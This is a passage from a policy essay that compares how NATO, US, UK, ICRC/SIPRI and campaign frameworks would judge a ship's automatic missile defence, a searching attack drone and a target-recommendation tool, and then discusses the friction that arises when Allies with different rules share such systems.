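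Some supporters have given up on the CCW. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by vote. In 2025, a draft Assembly resolution still called on the CCW's members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". If the Assembly opened its own negotiations, a majority could agree a strict text without Russian or American consent, but neither country would have to sign it. Both might accept a text negotiated within the CCW, but only if it required little beyond what they already do.

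## Three systems judged under each framework

Armed forces already use systems that the existing frameworks have to deal with, while diplomats are still arguing about a treaty. Three examples show how far those frameworks agree about real equipment: a ship's automatic defence against missiles, a drone that searches for vehicles to attack, and software that recommends targets to a human reviewer. Small details can change the verdict, so each example includes its assumptions.

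### The ship's defence

The American Aegis system and the Dutch Goalkeeper gun can both shoot down missiles automatically. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) listed 30 countries that had supervised defences of this kind for ships, bases or vehicles, or were developing them. Twelve are in NATO. Engagements are so short that the operator may not be able to prevent a first wrong shot, but they can stop the system from firing again. Because the operator is on the same ship or base, they can also override the hardware if the software fails.

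Suppose the crew of a warship on the open sea expects an attack. They switch the ship's defences to automatic for an hour while an operator watches. The system fires only at objects that move like anti-ship missiles, and no civilian ships or aircraft are within range.

### The searching drone

Munitions that search for their own targets are older than the current debate. In the 1980s the United States had a Tomahawk missile that could search for ships, and Israel's Harpy flies a pattern over a wide area looking for enemy radars. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no munition of this type in service other than the Harpy.

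By mid-2026, CSIS described automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. It named Russia's V2U as the closest anyone had come to a drone that does everything by itself. It is unclear how close the V2U is, because CSIS states in the same paper both that nobody has fielded such a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. There are clear incentives for autonomy, since jamming, hills or distance can cut a drone's link to its pilot, and a single strike by a remotely piloted drone typically takes three to six people.

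In one hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone over 10 square kilometres of farmland for 30 minutes to attack one type of enemy tank. There are reports of tanks in the area, but the commander has not seen any particular one. Civilians use a road that crosses the fields. The enemy is jamming the link, so nobody can watch the drone or recall it, but it destroys itself when the time runs out. Its makers have tested it and know how often it misidentifies a vehicle.

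### The recommendation tool

Existing targeting tools include the American Maven Smart System and, reportedly, Israel's Habsora. According to CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026, and its plan to connect its forces now effectively depends on the system.

Assume a similar tool sends one reviewer 30 recommendations an hour. This rate is invented and does not describe Maven or Habsora. The reviewer sees a summary and some images, then approves or rejects the target. Another unit attacks the approved targets without checking them again.

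The reviewer has an average of two minutes per target. If three doubtful cases in an hour take ten minutes each, the reviewer has 30 minutes for the other 27, or about 67 seconds each. The reviewer receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift.

### The verdicts

The American entries follow the text of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). All three systems must also comply with humanitarian law, whichever framework applies.

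| Framework | Ship's defence | Searching drone | Recommendation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | Permitted, with testing, human responsibility and a way to shut it down. No answer on live supervision | Permitted on the same terms. No answer on area, duration or who selects the targets | Permitted, with "appropriate" judgment and understanding. No answer on review time |
| US policy | Permitted without senior review | Permitted if senior officials approve it twice, or waive the review | Permitted; outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon system. No answer on review time |
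| UK policy | Permitted, with context-appropriate human involvement | No clear answer; depends on whether limits set in advance count as enough involvement | Permitted if people can exercise judgement over its outcomes. No answer on review time |
| SIPRI and ICRC measures | Permitted, with limits on targets, area and duration, and supervision | Forbidden by the ICRC's current restrictions, because civilians are present. No fixed rule in the joint 2020 report | No answer; the measures are for weapons |
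| Stop Killer Robots | Permitted, if meaningful human control is possible | Probably forbidden as used here | No answer; the treaty proposal is for weapons |

### Why the ship's defence passes

All five frameworks permit the ship's defence, but for different reasons. The American directive exempts supervised systems that protect crewed vessels against fast attacks. British policy accepts that some defences must open fire before a person can react. The ICRC and the campaigners can accept the system because it fires at missiles and the crew limits where and for how long it operates.

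The frameworks agree less if an airliner comes within range. The ICRC would restrict automatic weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, so the crew would have to switch the system to manual. The other frameworks have no such rule and would leave the decision to the commander, who must still take the precautions the law requires. The crew of the USS Vincennes faced a similar decision in 1988.

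A faster missile raises a problem specific to the American directive, whose exemption from senior review requires an operator who can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". As the earlier time budget showed, a hypersonic missile may leave no time for that. The system might still qualify if wasting one interceptor is acceptable, but not if the first mistaken shot could hit an aircraft with people aboard. The directive does not define "unacceptable", so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the system needs senior review.

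The crew in this example chose an hour for the automatic mode, but none of the five frameworks sets a numerical time limit that would rule out a week.

### Why the frameworks disagree about the drone

The frameworks treat the drone differently because its commander chooses a type of vehicle and an area, but not the specific vehicle it will hit. Under the American directive, this makes the drone an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval.

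The same drone might not need that approval if the commander used it differently. The directive treats some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even if they find the target only after launch, provided that crews use tactics that make the selected target likely to be the only one in view. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a pilot who fires a missile towards enemy aircraft that are still out of range of the missile's sensor. The pilot chooses where the missile will start searching so that it should detect only those aircraft.

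A drone resembles that missile if it scans a short stretch of road for one minute, just after an officer has seen three tanks there, but not if it scans 10 square kilometres of farmland for half an hour. The directive sets no area or duration at which homing becomes searching, so programme staff have some freedom to describe a weapon in a way that avoids a review.

A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also described the policy as stricter than it is, claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Taken literally, that would rule out the drone. But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further action from an operator, and sets out how officials can approve them.

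The ICRC would forbid the mission because of the civilians on the road, even if American officials approved it. It could accept the mission in an empty desert, because a tank is a military objective by nature and the drone destroys itself after 30 minutes. The ICRC accepts a weapon that can destroy itself where jamming makes supervision impossible. If the commander changed the target to pickup trucks, the ICRC would forbid the mission even in the desert, because a truck is not always military. The American directive would require a new review if the change went substantially beyond what officials had approved.

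The joint report from SIPRI and the ICRC is less categorical, with no absolute rule against civilians in the area. It recommends combining supervision with limits on the weapon and on its surroundings. Here the weapon is unsupervised and its surroundings are poorly controlled, so the user would have to rely almost entirely on the limits built into the weapon. The report's reasoning therefore counts heavily against the mission but does not strictly forbid it.

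For Stop Killer Robots, moving the drone to the desert would help but might not be enough. Article 36, a member of the campaign, accepts that one legal judgment can cover a group of vehicles the commander knows about, but this commander knows only that tanks may be somewhere in the area. The ICRC can accept limits that make the results predictable, but the campaign also wants someone to control the attack. A much smaller area and better information might satisfy both.

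Britain's position is the hardest to determine. The commander chose the target type, the area and the time limit, so there was some human involvement. The ministry could decide that this involvement was appropriate in the context, or that nobody was involved closely enough in the strike itself. Britain's promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons does not settle the question, because it depends on the same judgment.

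NATO's principles allow one Ally to field the drone and another to renounce it. Both Allies can name a responsible officer, test their systems and define how they will use them. The principles' rule on unintended behaviour may not cover a drone that attacks a tank, as intended, when a school bus is beside it.

Most of the disagreement would disappear if a working link let an operator approve each tank before the attack. The drone would no longer select its own targets, so the ICRC's restrictions on autonomous weapons would not apply. The United States would class the drone as semi-autonomous if it had no other mode. But the operator could not approve targets if an enemy jammed the link.

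### Why the tool escapes most of the rules

The ICRC's restrictions and the campaign's treaty proposal are the strictest of the five frameworks on the drone, but they do not address the recommendation tool. The tool formally meets Article 36's demand for a human judgment on each attack, because someone looks at every target. But that person may not be able to make a real legal judgment in two minutes, or in 67 seconds.

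Attaching the tool to a weapon would bring it under the American directive but would not trigger a senior review. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that finds, points out and ranks targets, as long as an operator decides which to attack. The Defense Department's principles for AI apply whether or not the tool is attached to a weapon. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" but do not specify how long that judgment should take.

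CSIS's proposed change to the directive would cover this tool only on one reading. The proposal's formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which this tool cannot do. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include this tool. If the Pentagon adopted the broader version, it would need to define the scope carefully, because a program that sorts drone video can also contribute to a killing.

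British policy is the most demanding because it treats the ability to exercise judgement over a system's outcomes as essential. An assessor could conclude that one reviewer with 30 targets an hour, or two minutes for each, lacks that ability. The team could then slow the tool down or add staff. At 30 targets an hour, giving each target ten minutes would take five reviewers. But British policy does not require ten minutes, and another assessor could accept two minutes.

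The ICRC separately argues that tools which influence how forces use weapons need a legal review. Reviewers could examine what a person can check in two minutes, but the ICRC has not proposed a minimum time either. Militaries are likely to face pressure to decide faster. CSIS argues that people cannot process the data or keep up with the pace of future drone warfare, and wants AI at the core of the software that directs drones.

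### When two Allies share a system

A joint operation could involve one Ally that has approved the searching drone and a stricter Ally that requires a person to select every target. Both have accepted NATO's principles. NATO intended the principles to help Allies work together, but it also stated that they do not "affect or supersede" existing national and international commitments, so the stricter Ally keeps its rule.

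| Question | What NATO's principles settle | What the Allies must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system? | There must be clear human responsibility | Which country's officer it is |
| What is it for? | It needs a well-defined use | Which uses each country's forces may join |
| Who tests it? | There must be testing throughout its life, under NATO or national procedures | Whether to accept another country's results |
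| Who can stop it? | There must be a way to respond to unintended behaviour | Whether a partner with legal doubts may order a stop |
| Can one Ally's data guide another's attack? | No specific rule | What each country will share, and on what conditions |

Governments often set limits, called national caveats, on what their troops may do under allied command. The stricter Ally could forbid its officers to launch or command the drones and refuse to let the drones take off from its territory. The permissive Ally would then fly the missions by itself.

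Data is harder to control than people or bases. The stricter Ally's aircraft might photograph the farmland and send the images to a shared map, which the permissive Ally's commander then uses to choose where the drone will search. The stricter Ally would then have helped direct the attack, even though none of its people used the drone. It could attach conditions to the images, but someone would have to keep track of those conditions as the data moved between systems. It could also withhold the images, but if they were the only ones that showed civilians on the road, withholding them could make the attack more dangerous.

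Sharing the recommendation tool would cause a different problem. Suppose each Ally provides one reviewer, and the stricter Ally requires ten minutes for each target. Its reviewer can check six of the 30 recommendations in an hour. The permissive Ally's reviewer must check the other 24 and has two and a half minutes for each.

Four-fifths of the targets would still get a short review, so the stricter Ally's rule would protect few people outside the fifth its own reviewer handles. The permissive Ally might also complain that its partner was doing only a fifth of the work. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing before the operation on a minimum review time, but NATO's principles do not require them to.

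The ship's defence is the easiest of the three to share, because both Allies permit it. The American exemption covers "networked" defence of crewed vessels and is not expressly limited to American ones, so an American system might protect an Allied frigate without a senior review. The Allies would still have to exchange reliable data on friendly aircraft. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after failing to identify it as friendly.

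### CSET's comparison of Allied approaches

*Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warned about this kind of friction before NATO adopted its principles. It compared the American approach with those of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Because it left out autonomy in weapons and concentrated on software for intelligence, planning and command, it bears more directly on the recommendation tool and shared data than on the drone.

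Stanley-Lockman found more agreement than disagreement. All the countries wanted AI to comply with the law and keep people central, and they wanted ethical risks addressed early in design. But allies might send forces with different legal authority and rules of engagement, which could leave them unable to work together. And if some countries set a higher standard for the systems they contribute, their partners might think those countries were not taking an equal share of the risk to life. The different time limits for the two reviewers could easily lead to that complaint.

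NATO commanders had similar concerns. In 2018 General Denis Mercier, then in charge of the Alliance's long-term military development, told its leaders that legal, ethical and political differences could "endanger our capacity to operate together".

Some of the differences came from civilian rules. Several European Union countries voluntarily applied the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to their armed forces. Canada's defence department had to follow the government's general directive on automated decisions. An Ally with such rules might hesitate to put phone records into a partner's targeting tool, even if it did not object to the tool itself.

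France treated control over its own technology as part of responsible AI, and Australia had similar concerns. Stanley-Lockman thought this goal could conflict with cooperation, especially if buying American systems made an Ally dependent on them. A country that cannot inspect or change a partner's software may struggle to show that its officers understand what they are approving.

Shared equipment can raise these questions before anyone goes to war. Germany, France and Spain were jointly planning a combat aircraft, and Airbus and a German research institute had set up a forum on its responsible use of AI. When Stanley-Lockman wrote, the forum's expert panel was entirely German. The forum's engineers considered operator training and cyber security to be of relatively little ethical concern, while the American approach would treat both as relevant to safe AI.

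The comparison is limited as evidence because its main table draws on official policy for the United States, research by defence scientists for Britain, and a framework for human enhancement for Canada. Stanley-Lockman also acknowledged that many of the documents were not binding and that the absence of a principle from a document did not prove disagreement. The study gives good reasons to expect friction, but it could not measure how these frameworks would perform in an operation.

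Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had already shared data for Project Maven and tried out common command software in a 2018 exercise. To find problems early, Stanley-Lockman proposed that such exercises also test the countries' ethical requirements. In the example of the shared tool, an exercise would quickly show that one reviewer was passing most of the work to the other.

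### Newer evidence

Allies now have more reason to settle these questions, because NATO's 2024 strategy calls for growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance. The strategy also calls for common assessment templates and a shared testing network, which could make it easier for Allies to trust each other's results. The Data and AI Review Board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum for Allies, could help with this, but it cannot require a government to accept a partner's drone.

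The war in Ukraine shows that sharing across borders is technically possible. CSIS reports that Ukraine's Delta software takes in intelligence from partner countries and works with NATO standards and a Polish artillery system, although Ukraine is not a NATO member. CSIS also expects political obstacles. It wants the US military to own its main command software partly because Allied governments might refuse a particular company's product. This fits Stanley-Lockman's concern about dependence, although CSIS presents refusal as a risk and gives no example of it.

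American legislators have raised the danger to Allied forces more directly. In a June 2026 letter about revising the directive, Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire against partner forces or harm civilians in countries that host American troops. Those countries might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace. An enemy could also try to provoke such an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

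Gallego also asked whether, and how often, the Pentagon briefs Allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in or moves through their territory. The 2023 directive does not require such briefings. It mentions multinational operations only in a provision on doctrine, and leaves foreign sales to the department's existing procedures. So a host government with strict rules might not know that it needed to object.

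The letter contains questions but no report of an incident. There appears to be no public account of a NATO operation that broke down because Allies had different rules on AI. This may be because officers resolve the differences privately, or because Allies have not yet shared the most contentious systems in combat.
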